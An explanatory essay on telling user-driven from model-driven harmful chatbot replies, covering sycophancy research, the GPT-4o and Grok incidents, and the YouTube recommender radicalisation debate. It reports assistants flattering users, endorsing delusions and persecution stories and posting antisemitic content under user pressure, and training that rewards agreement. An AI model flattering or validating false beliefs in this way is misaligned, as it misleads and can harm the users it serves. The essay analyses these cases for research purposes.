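# Telling user-driven from model-driven harmful outputs in conversational AI

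## What it means for a user or a model to drive a harmful reply

A small share of replies from conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are harmful. An assistant may praise a ruinous plan, endorse a delusion or an extreme political view, or encourage someone to hurt themselves. People who investigate such a reply usually want to know how much of it to attribute to the model and how much to the user. *Model disposition* is how likely a model is to reply in a given way, across the conversations it might have. *User steering* is anything in the user's messages, deliberate or not, that makes a given kind of reply more likely.

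In an invented case, a user tells an assistant about a pattern in the prime numbers that they believe explains gravity. The assistant replies that the idea is striking and that few people see such connections. The user says that physicists have not answered any emails and wonders whether the physicists are hiding something. The assistant replies that established science has often suppressed revolutionary work and that this may be the most important theory of the century. The user decides to quit their job on Monday to finish the theory, and the assistant offers to draft the resignation letter.

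In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found some in which the assistant validated persecution stories and grandiose spiritual claims with words such as "CONFIRMED". Such conversations were rare. Fewer than one in a thousand of those analysed had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

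The assistant might have urged caution instead of offering the letter if a different model had been used, if the user had asked for the weak points of the theory, or if its own first reply had been less enthusiastic. These are *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different. They need not all be true. For example, a different model might have changed the outcome while a less enthusiastic first reply would not have. Much of the confusion over who "drove" a reply arises because people don't say which change they have in mind.

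### How a reply comes about

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software randomly draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. In a conversation, the input is the *history*, which is everything said before the reply, including the model's earlier replies. Because the draw is random, the same history can lead to different replies, so a single harmful reply shows that the model can produce it there but is little evidence of how often it would. Because the history includes the model's earlier replies, flattery in the first reply can affect every later one.

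The rule by which a model turns a conversation so far into a distribution over next replies is its *policy*, written π. The user's behaviour also depends on what has gone before. Write u_t for the user's message at turn t and a_t for the assistant's reply to it. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give the standard factorisation for a conversation of T turns:

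P(conversation) = ∏ P(u_t | history) × π(a_t | history, u_t), multiplied over t = 1, …, T

In this formula, "history" means everything before turn t, so it doesn't include the user's latest message, u_t. The factor P(u_t | history) is the probability that a user drawn from some population sends u_t after that history. The factor π(a_t | history, u_t) is the probability that the model then replies with a_t.

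The formula has a separate factor for each party's rule of behaviour, but this does not settle who drove a harmful reply, because both rules shape the transcript. If another model's policy replaces π, the function P(u_t | history) stays the same, but the user's actual messages change because the user is now answering different replies. In the invented case, the plan to resign came after the assistant had spoken of suppressed genius. Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the problem with the label "frustrated user", which an annotator attaches to a log after reading all of it. If the assistant in that log caused the frustration by giving useless answers, the label reflects the assistant's behaviour as much as the user's. Labels such as "insistent" or "delusional" can have the same problem.

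### Why training can produce flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or the user's interests. The usual explanation is how developers train assistants. They first train a model to predict a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and finally adjust it towards responses that score well on a reward signal. That signal commonly depends on human approval, and people sometimes approve of responses that tell them they are right.

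Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this last step makes matters worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let x be a prompt, y a reply, r(x, y) the reward and β the strength of the optimisation. In the idealised case training turns the starting policy into

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

so that each reply gains or loses probability according to its reward. Agreement with a user's false belief then becomes more common exactly when, among the replies the starting model would give, agreement goes together with a higher value of the exponential weight. The size of the shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing. A model that almost never agrees at the outset gives training little to amplify.

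To measure how often agreeing with a user's mistaken belief earns a higher average reward than correcting it, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states such a belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

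In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and fuel their anger and doubts. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

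Two 2026 papers make it less clear how much of models' sycophancy comes from human approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable reply slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often when agreement was warranted.

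Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, split the behaviour in two. Deference to a claim in the prompt was present in every base model they tested, before any fine-tuning. Dropping a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models and appeared in every later checkpoint. (Yang and colleagues did see base models give way in conversation, but under rebuttals that escalated to reasons and citations, where Yao and colleagues used a bare objection.)

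Given these results, human approval is unlikely to be the sole cause, and in the open models it was probably not the main one. The results are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training stages. The dispute matters less for attribution, because the tendency is already part of π before a user types anything, whichever stage produced it.

### Choosing what to compare

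An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, which researchers state before choosing a method. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, list the estimands that researchers often conflate when they use conversations with an AI as the treatment in an experiment. They consider outcomes measured in the person afterwards, such as a political attitude. Most of the list also applies when the outcome is whether the assistant's reply does harm. Four quantities matter most here.

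| Quantity | What changes | What stays fixed | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap | The underlying model | The population of users and the product around the model | Would users like this one get fewer such replies from another model? |
| Message effect | One message | Everything before it, and the policy | Would the assistant have offered the letter if the user had asked for objections? |
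| Policy effect | The whole rule π, including instructions and settings | The population of users | Would a revised version of the assistant produce fewer such replies? |
| Effect of a realised conversation | The entire transcript | The person | Would this user be better off after a different conversation? |

A model swap is a narrow kind of policy change, worth distinguishing from other kinds because a company can change π a good deal without changing the model.

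Random assignment, the standard tool for causal questions, answers only some of them. Fresh and Shin explain why with a study in which researchers randomly assign people to a polite or a rude chatbot and then ask about their trust in democratic institutions. A therapist and an internet troll are both assigned the rude chatbot. The therapist gets calmer replies within a few messages, while the troll insults the chatbot and the exchange turns vicious.

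Participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the two groups are alike on average, and the difference in their outcomes is the effect of the assignment. It is also the effect of the policy, as long as the chatbot runs the same way for everyone and does not, for instance, adapt to what earlier participants told it.

Suppose the researchers now want to estimate the effect of a *rude conversation* on trust in institutions. If they compare people whose conversations turned out rude with people whose conversations stayed civil, they will be comparing different kinds of people. Personality affects how far a person trusts institutions, and it also affects what the person writes, which shapes the chatbot's later messages. This is *confounding*, distortion that arises when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and randomizing at the start of the conversation does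 not remove it. Estimates of the effect of a single rude message at, say, the fifth turn are confounded in the same way. Adjusting for the history so far helps only if the written record captures everything relevant about the person. Almost every long history is also unique, so there may be no comparable conversation in which the chatbot said something else.

Fresh and Shin describe a further problem, which remains even when researchers randomise the messages themselves. A rude message may also be longer, more emotional or more personal than a polite one. Any difference in outcome reflects the combined effect of these features, and attributing it to rudeness alone requires a further assumption. An evaluator who replaces a flattering message with a plain one and reports "the effect of flattery" makes the same kind of assumption.

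The main remedy is to randomise closer to what researchers want to study, by letting the conversation run to a chosen turn and drawing the next message at random there. The result holds for the conversation histories at which they intervened, but may not hold for others.

An evaluator can run a model from an identical conversation history as many times as the budget allows, which Fresh and Shin's researchers cannot do with people. The evaluator can therefore measure the effect of one user message on the very next reply by keeping everything before the message fixed, changing the message, and counting harmful replies under each version. This advantage is lost once the question includes what the user would have said next, because P(u_t | history) describes the behavior of people, who cannot be rerun.

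### Two models and two kinds of user

Sometimes there is no single answer to how much the model and the users each contributed to harmful replies, even when every relevant rate is known exactly. Suppose two assistants serve two kinds of user, calm and insistent, and each person's kind is settled before the conversation begins.

| | Harmful replies to calm users | Harmful replies to insistent users | Share of its users who are calm | Rate in its logs |
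|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Model B | 3% | 40% | 50% | 21.5% |

The logged rates are weighted averages. For A, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, and for B, 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 40% = 21.5%. The gap is 19.6 percentage points. B does worse than A with both kinds of user, but it also has a harder *user mix* (the proportions of different kinds of users or requests that a model receives).

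Holding the mix fixed isolates the model's effect. If B served A's users, its rate would be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%, which is 4.8 points above A's, so the model would account for 4.8 points of the gap and the users for the other 14.8. If instead A served B's users, its rate would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, which is 16.0 points below B's, so the model would account for 16.0 points and the users for 3.6.

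The two models differ by 2 points with calm users and by 30 with insistent ones, so the effect of swapping them depends on how many users are insistent. B's maker could therefore truthfully report that the model explains a quarter of the gap, and a critic that it explains four fifths. Fresh and Shin make the general point that the same effects in each context can average to different totals in populations where the contexts occur in different proportions.

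Multiplying the 0.4 change in the share of insistent users by the 28-point difference between those two effects gives 11.2 points. This part of the gap arises only because the worse model and the harder users occurred together, and no calculation can assign it to one or the other, because the two influences interact. User and model shares are unique when the influences simply add up. If B's rates had been 3% and 12%, two points above A's with each kind of user, the model's share would have been two points under either mix.

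The choice of scale matters too. B's logged rate is 11.3 times A's. Replacing A with B multiplies the rate by 3.5 with A's users and by 3.9 with B's, so the two estimates of the model's effect nearly agree as ratios. Averaging the two orders in points attributes 10.4 points to the model and 9.2 to the users, but no decision open to anyone would change the rate by 10.4 points. It seems better to pick the comparison that fits the decision. A company that runs A and is thinking of moving its users to B should expect the rate of harmful replies to rise by 4.8 points, and one that runs B and could switch to A should expect it to fall by 16.0 points.

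All this assumes that insistence is a fixed trait. If B's flattery makes calm people insistent, B causes part of the effect listed under "users" in the table, and holding the user mix fixed hides B's contribution. Real logs add further confounds, such as people choosing which assistant to use.

### Sycophancy as a disposition to be steered

Users often do ask for the harmful replies they get, but that is only a partial defence of the model. In the example, insistence raises model B's rate of harmful replies by 37 points, from 3% to 40%, and raises model A's by 9. The users' pressure explains why B does worse with insistent people than with calm ones, but B's larger increase under the same pressure is due to a difference between the models.

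Sycophancy is a disposition of this kind. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias they study as a preference for whatever stance the user has signalled, so training can reward agreement with opposite views on the same topic. A model with a fixed political slant, by contrast, favours one side whoever is asking. An evaluator who averages over users on both sides might find no slant in a sycophantic model, even though it tells each user they are right.

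Yao and colleagues measure how easily a model gives way by putting multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B". The *gap* is the model's lead, in log-probability, for its own answer over the suggested one, and the *push* is how much the added line reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A count of changed answers therefore depends on both, so a model may change its answers less often than another even if the user's words move it just as far. When a user objected after the answer and named an alternative, most of the fine-tuned models gave up answers with a large gap about as readily as those with a small one. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should yield less where it had been more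 confident.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured both influences in the same study. They sent the same 3,298 prewritten user messages to 14 models and counted how often each model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified what the user said. The average rate was 34.2% when the user signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when the user signalled a lot, so the wording affected the replies. The rate also ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models given identical messages.

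In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes Musk as saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Musk pointed to the users' role, but the excessive compliance he described is a property of Grok.

It would be the opposite mistake to call every harmful reply model-driven because every reply comes from π, since that would erase the distinction between user-driven and model-driven replies. Steerability is also much of what makes an assistant useful. A novelist who asks for a fanatic's speech, for example, should get one. Steerability counts against a model when it leads to replies that the model ought not to give and that other models, or an earlier version of the same one, would not have given at the same history.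 If a user works for thirty messages to extract something dangerous and every comparable model gives way at that point, this model's disposition explains little about why the user got it.

### The product around the model

People usually use a model through a product, which adds a *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer that users normally do not see), often a memory of earlier conversations, and an interface that affects what people type and see. In the notation used here, the history includes text from the product that the user did not write in that conversation. The product changes the replies even when the model and the user's words stay the same, so an attribution needs to count it as a separate factor.

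These influences are hard to separate in the Grok incident. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*; an outdated instruction had led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the team as saying that the faulty update dated from July 7 and was live for 16 hours. This account and Musk's can both be true. An instruction to mirror users makes a chatbot easier to steer, users supply the extremism, and the model's own disposition determines how far it goes along. Separating the instruction's effect from the model's would require running the same model on the same posts without the instruction.

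Before OpenAI had finished withdrawing the faulty April 2025 update, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something close to memory by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message. When the profile matched the person the message was written for, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across the 14 models. A profile of someone else changed the rate little, and a long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions lowered it slightly, so extra text alone did not cause the rise. The users were synthetic, and the figure does not estimate how often memory has this effect in deployed products, which can behave differently from bare models. The rise was 0.3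 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A product team that added the same memory feature to both would get very different results, so here too the contributions of product and model do not simply add up.

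## What the dispute over YouTube's recommendations showed

Before chatbots became common, researchers spent several years on a similar attribution problem with YouTube's *recommender*, the software that chooses which videos appear on a viewer's homepage and beside the current video. If someone ends up watching white-supremacist videos, the recommender may have led them to the videos, or they may have searched for them on their own. These causes are hard to tell apart because the recommender learns from what people watch, and people choose partly from what it offers.

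In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommender promoted increasingly extreme videos because these kept people watching, and wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The claim was plausible because YouTube itself said that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time, and journalists had described people whose lives were upended by what they found online. YouTube changed the recommender in 2019 and later claimed to have halved the viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" that came from recommendations. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, note that nobody had independently checked such claims against data on what people watched.

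### Following the recommendations

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined where YouTube's recommendations led for 349 channels, sorted into mainstream media and three political communities. The mildest community was the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects. The "alt-lite" entertained white-supremacist ideas while disowning them, and the "alt-right" embraced them. The researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who takes five random steps through them, favouring the more frequent ones. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the viewer reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries through channel recommendations, but only about once in 2,000 through video recommendations.

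The team also used 72 million comments to track users over time. Users who at first commented only on the milder channels consistently went on to comment on alt-right ones in later years. This is evidence that users moved, but it does not show why. The researchers wrote that the study's limitations kept them from making strong claims about the recommender, and Tubefilter (2020) quotes Horta Ribeiro telling a conference that it is "very hard to make the claim that the radicalization is due to YouTube".

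In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) used a similar method but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Every day they collected the recommendations that YouTube showed an anonymous visitor on 816 mostly political channels. They concluded that the algorithm favours mainstream news and "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content. Critics objected at once that the visitor had no viewing history. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that generic recommendations are the wrong thing to study, because social media algorithms get their power from tailoring suggestions to each person. Tufekci mocked the idea of studying a recommender without logging in.

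Ledwich and Zaitsev had already acknowledged this limit in their paper, where they wrote that they did not expect a drastic difference for logged-in users, judging by a description of the system that YouTube's engineers had published. In a later reply to Narayanan, which Quartz also describes, they cited "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists, who were complaining that the algorithm sent traffic to Fox News. Ledwich also pointed out, in an interview that the Columbia Journalism Review describes, that much of the research on the other side lacked personal data too. This is true of Horta Ribeiro's audit, but the lack of personal data weakens both studies. The two studies were also closer in their numbers than in their conclusions. According to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), about 5% of the paths in Horta Ribeiro's audit led from moderate to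 extreme channels, compared with 16% in Ledwich and Zaitsev's (11% towards the left and 5% towards the right).

Later audits supplied the missing history. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an early experiment with personalised accounts on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, in which only YouTube promoted extreme content. The largest audit of this kind is that of Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They ran 100,000 *sock puppets*, automated browsers that pose as users. Each puppet watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, opened the homepage, and then followed the "up next" suggestion up to 20 times in a row. (The puppets did not log in either, but YouTube can personalise through browser cookies.)

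Personalisation affected what the puppets were shown. The first video on the homepage matched the puppet's leaning 58% of the time for very left-wing puppets and 65.5% of the time for very right-wing ones. But successive suggestions were not much more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average like-minded video moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones. The share of suggestions from channels on lists of "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of puppets received at least one such suggestion. Those lists have categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as for QAnon, so these figures do not measure exposure to extremism alone.

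The 2022 preprint presented this audit as evidence that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", but the published paper reports no meaningful rise in ideological extremity. Even the weaker finding applies to a viewer who accepts every suggestion, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

### Following the viewers

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), a panel study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 people between 2016 and 2019. The researchers expected that if the recommender was to blame, people would watch more radical political content on YouTube than they sought out elsewhere. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary, people's tastes on the site instead correlated strongly with their tastes off it. Viewing also did not become more radical,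 on average, over long sessions. These results favour the view that people brought their preferences with them, but they do not prove it, because someone drawn to a movement through YouTube might then visit that movement's websites, which would produce the same correlation.

Chen and colleagues added data on what YouTube recommended. In 2020, they had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded both the recommendations on screen and the videos watched. Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of extremist channel videos. About half of the visits to extremist videos came directly from outside YouTube, compared with about 41% for ordinary videos, so outside links are only a modest part of how extremist viewing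 differs from ordinary viewing.

The researchers also gave "rabbit hole" a strict definition and counted how often one occurred, adding a condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an "alternative" or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they came from | 0.07% | 5.4% |
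| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions make sense if a subscription is a sign of prior demand. But if a person found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018, subscribed, and kept watching it, their viewing in 2020 would not count as a rabbit hole. Chen and colleagues raise a similar worry, that susceptible people may already have been radicalised before the 2019 changes, and they treat their count as a lower bound. They also found that participants' hostile sexism, reported in a 2018 survey, predicted how much alternative and extremist video they watched in 2020. The attitude therefore came before the viewing the study measured, but it may have followed earlier viewing.

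### Why the audits and the panels disagreed

The audits suggested that YouTube's recommender favours fringe content, and the panels suggested that most people reach that content in other ways. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to show how both can be true. Their model has 600 users, ranging from left to right politically, and 600 videos on five topics. Far-left and far-right videos have high value for a few users and very little for the rest. The simulated recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose viewing is most similar to a given person's and suggests videos that those users watched.

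When simulated newcomers picked at random from the suggestions, fringe content crept up. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of suggestions rose from roughly 13% to 17% over 20 steps. The picture changed when newcomers picked according to their own tastes. To judge this, the researchers compared what users watched with what they would have chosen from the whole catalogue with no recommender at all:

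baseline share of a topic = value to the user of all videos on that topic ÷ value to the user of all videos

By their definition, a recommender *amplifies* a topic if the user watches more of it than this baseline. On average, the simulated users watched less far-left and far-right content than the baseline. Most users rarely chose these videos when offered them, so the recommender offered them less. This effect depends on how niche a topic is, so it would apply equally to a nonpolitical topic such as Japanese carpentry.

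The researchers call the model something like an existence proof, because they tried only one set of parameters. The model also assumes that each user's tastes stay fixed, so no recommendation within it can radicalise anyone. The simulation explains why a bot that clicks blindly is a poor guide to what people will watch, but it cannot test Tufekci's fear that the recommendations change what people want.

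Neither audits nor panel studies could isolate the recommender's effect. Suppose a bot that accepts every suggestion ends up watching a lot of partisan video. The recommender is responsible only if an otherwise identical viewer who ignored it would have watched less, and an audit has no such viewer. A panel tracks real viewers, but it can't record what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* and designed an experiment to supply the missing comparison. Two members of the team, Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, had also worked on the 2019 audit.

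### The counterfactual-bot experiment

The researchers started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They took sequences of 120 consecutive videos from people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and grouped these histories by the politics of the news in them. About 66% of the histories were mostly centrist, and 1.12% were mostly far-right. The main experiment used 125 histories, which the researchers call "focal users". Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 came from the far-right group, including 17 in the heaviest category.

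For each history the procedure was as follows.

1. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube then had the same evidence about the tastes of all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
3. The other three watched 60 videos by rule. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.
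4. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the four paths. They planned three runs for each history, because YouTube's suggestions vary even for identical accounts, and completed 2.61 on average.

They then subtracted one path from the other:

preference = experience − algorithm

*Experience* is the partisan score of what the control bot watched, and *algorithm* is the score of what a rule-following bot watched. Among right-leaning viewers, a positive difference means that the real person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have served on its own. According to the 2023 preprint of the same title by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, the difference was small for centrist viewers (an effect size below 0.2) and larger for viewers with more far-right histories.

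The researchers also fitted a regression to the differences. The table gives its intercept and how much the difference grew with each far-right video among the 60 that the bots had in common.

| Rule | Intercept (interval) | Added per far-right video |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the sidebar | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | 0.003 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | 0.002 |

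Partisan scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos, so the intercepts are between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation. Unless the researchers centred the other variables first, which the published formula does not indicate, each intercept describes a viewer with no centrist, right or far-right videos in the shared history, not an average effect. In the other column, twenty more far-right videos in the shared history go with a gap about 0.06 wider between the real person and the bot that took the top sidebar video. The gap did not change noticeably over the 60 steps, which is evidence against a slow slide into extremism for a viewer who keeps accepting suggestions.

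A second experiment tested how long the recommender takes to stop suggesting far-right videos once a viewer loses interest. Bots followed a far-right history for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist person's history. Sidebar suggestions became indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's within about 30 videos of the switch, however long the earlier history. The homepage also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the decline. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so these figures may not hold at a normal viewing pace.

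### What the subtraction leaves in

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that since 2019 viewers' own preferences have mostly determined what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, made their viewing more moderate. Their experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that heavy far-right viewers would see videos that were less partisan if they followed only the recommender's suggestions. The broader conclusion requires assumptions that the experiment does not test.

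All four bots used the same YouTube recommender but chose videos by different rules, so the experiment varied the viewer rather than the recommender. The control bot also does not show what a person would watch without recommendations, because the real person had been seeing YouTube's suggestions all along and had presumably clicked on some of them. Suppose a viewer would watch videos with an average score of 0.10 without recommendations. With recommendations, the viewer picks the most partisan ones on offer, and the average rises to 0.16. A bot that always takes the top suggestion averages 0.12. The formula gives a preference of 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04, which makes the recommender look moderating even though recommendations raised this viewer's score by 0.06.

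The formula counts as preference everything that made the real path differ from the rule, including searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. Some of these reflect what a person wants, but a link may equally reflect what a friend posted. The researchers tested the effect of subscriptions by having the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribe to their three most-visited channels, and they got very similar results. They found much the same with far-left histories.

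A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more moderate politics, either. If the recommender steers a bot from far-right commentary to cooking videos, the average falls even though the bot has seen no opposing view. The experiment also has the least data on the people who matter most to the dispute. The 144 histories in the far-right group came from 90 people, and the heaviest category had only 17 histories. All the viewing was on desktop computers.

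Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the recommender that Tufekci criticised. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to the years after 2019. If YouTube's changes worked as the company claimed, the early critics and the later experimenters could each be right about the system they studied.

Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) argue in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* that studies which begin from an established viewing history, including those using counterfactual bots, are poorly suited to showing what YouTube promotes before it knows anything about the viewer. They ran more than 12,000 sessions with blank profiles in the French "News" section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Among the political figures whose videos YouTube recommended, those of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible. This is compatible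 with the bot experiment, which measured a departure from real people's viewing in a different country. A blank profile removes the individual's preferences, but the recommender has still learned from what millions of other people watch, so a lean towards the extremes may partly reflect their demand.

The bots also did not change the supply of videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) treats extremism as a product of both what people watch and what creators make, which both respond to the platform's incentives. If a recommender rewards inflammatory videos, creators may make more of them, and viewers may then reach them by subscription, which the subtraction would count as viewer preference.

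### Changing the algorithm and keeping the person

A more direct test is to change the recommender while keeping the viewer the same. Platforms can do this easily. Outsiders usually cannot, but they can build a video site that resembles YouTube and randomly vary what it recommends to volunteers. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, describe an experiment in which Twitter and academic researchers randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. They report that the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, with no sign that it favoured extreme groups.

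Efstratiou and colleagues compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same 806 Americans, captured at the same time in February 2023, an approach they call "counterfactual feeds". Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than others did, whatever the user's politics. The advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Elon Musk replied to or reposted it, and a few other traits. They present this as a description, not a strict causal estimate. Because the design compares the feeds at one moment, it also misses how months with one feed might change which accounts people follow.

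Another approach lets the researcher control the user's behaviour without reducing it to a script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary "young progressive" sock puppet differs from an "old conservative" one both in the details it displays to the platform and in how it behaves. They ran 1,120 accounts on X, each operated by a language model with one of 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but could display a different age, gender or location. These details affected the feed in different directions for particular personas but had almost no effect when averaged over all of them, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that X ignored the details.

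Results like these may not last. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok. An audit more than three years older had found that following an account influenced later suggestions most, but in early 2025 the strongest influence was how long the bot watched a video. TikTok's recommender may have changed, but the "follow" button also seemed not to work on the website, even for ordinary accounts. Using a different measure of personalisation or slightly changing the simulated user's interests could also reverse a finding. Chance was probably not the reason, because scenarios the team ran twice within a short period gave matching results.

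### What carries over to chatbots

Giving several bots the same past and then letting them diverge also works for chatbots, and takes much less effort there. Hosseinmardi and colleagues needed more than 150 Google accounts and days of viewing to create matching histories. With a language model, an evaluator can simply reuse the same written history, including with a second model. Outsiders studying YouTube had to vary the viewer and infer the recommender's influence, but evaluators of chatbots can often swap the model itself, at least where the developer sells direct access to it. They may still be unable to access the finished product's memory and hidden instructions.

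In both settings, however, the system may already have influenced the user's behavior. Earlier recommendations may partly explain which videos a real viewer watches, just as a chatbot's earlier flattery may partly explain a user's insistence. A comparison that begins at the twentieth message will attribute that insistence to the user. Starting the comparison earlier in the conversation reduces this error, but researchers could not do the same on YouTube, where the influence may go back years.

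Another difference is that recommenders pick from existing videos, while chatbots write new text in answer to the user. A determined viewer can reach the same video through a subscription or a link, so the routes people took were useful evidence about demand. In the invented case of the user with a theory of primes and gravity, the reply calling it perhaps the most important theory of the century did not exist until the model wrote it in response. Even convincing evidence that the user wanted praise would not show whether another model would have supplied it. Researchers also have to judge each chatbot reply separately, whereas most of the YouTube researchers could give every video on a channel the same label.

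On YouTube, a bot can keep watching indefinitely by always taking the top suggestion, with almost no input of its own. Conversation has no exact equivalent, because a chatbot's user has to write something. The closest match may be a user who answers "yes" to whatever the assistant offers, such as a draft of a resignation letter. But "yes" also signals approval, which can make further flattery more likely, so even this user influences the conversation. The results of any simulation will therefore depend partly on how the simulated user speaks.

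The amplification paradox applies to chatbots with little change. Testing a chatbot with users who push relentlessly towards a delusion shows what the model does under that pressure, but not how often people apply it. The panels suggest that very few people may do so, just as 0.6% of Chen and colleagues' sample did most of the extremist viewing. Averaging over typical users could miss these people, and collecting only their worst conversations would make harm look common.

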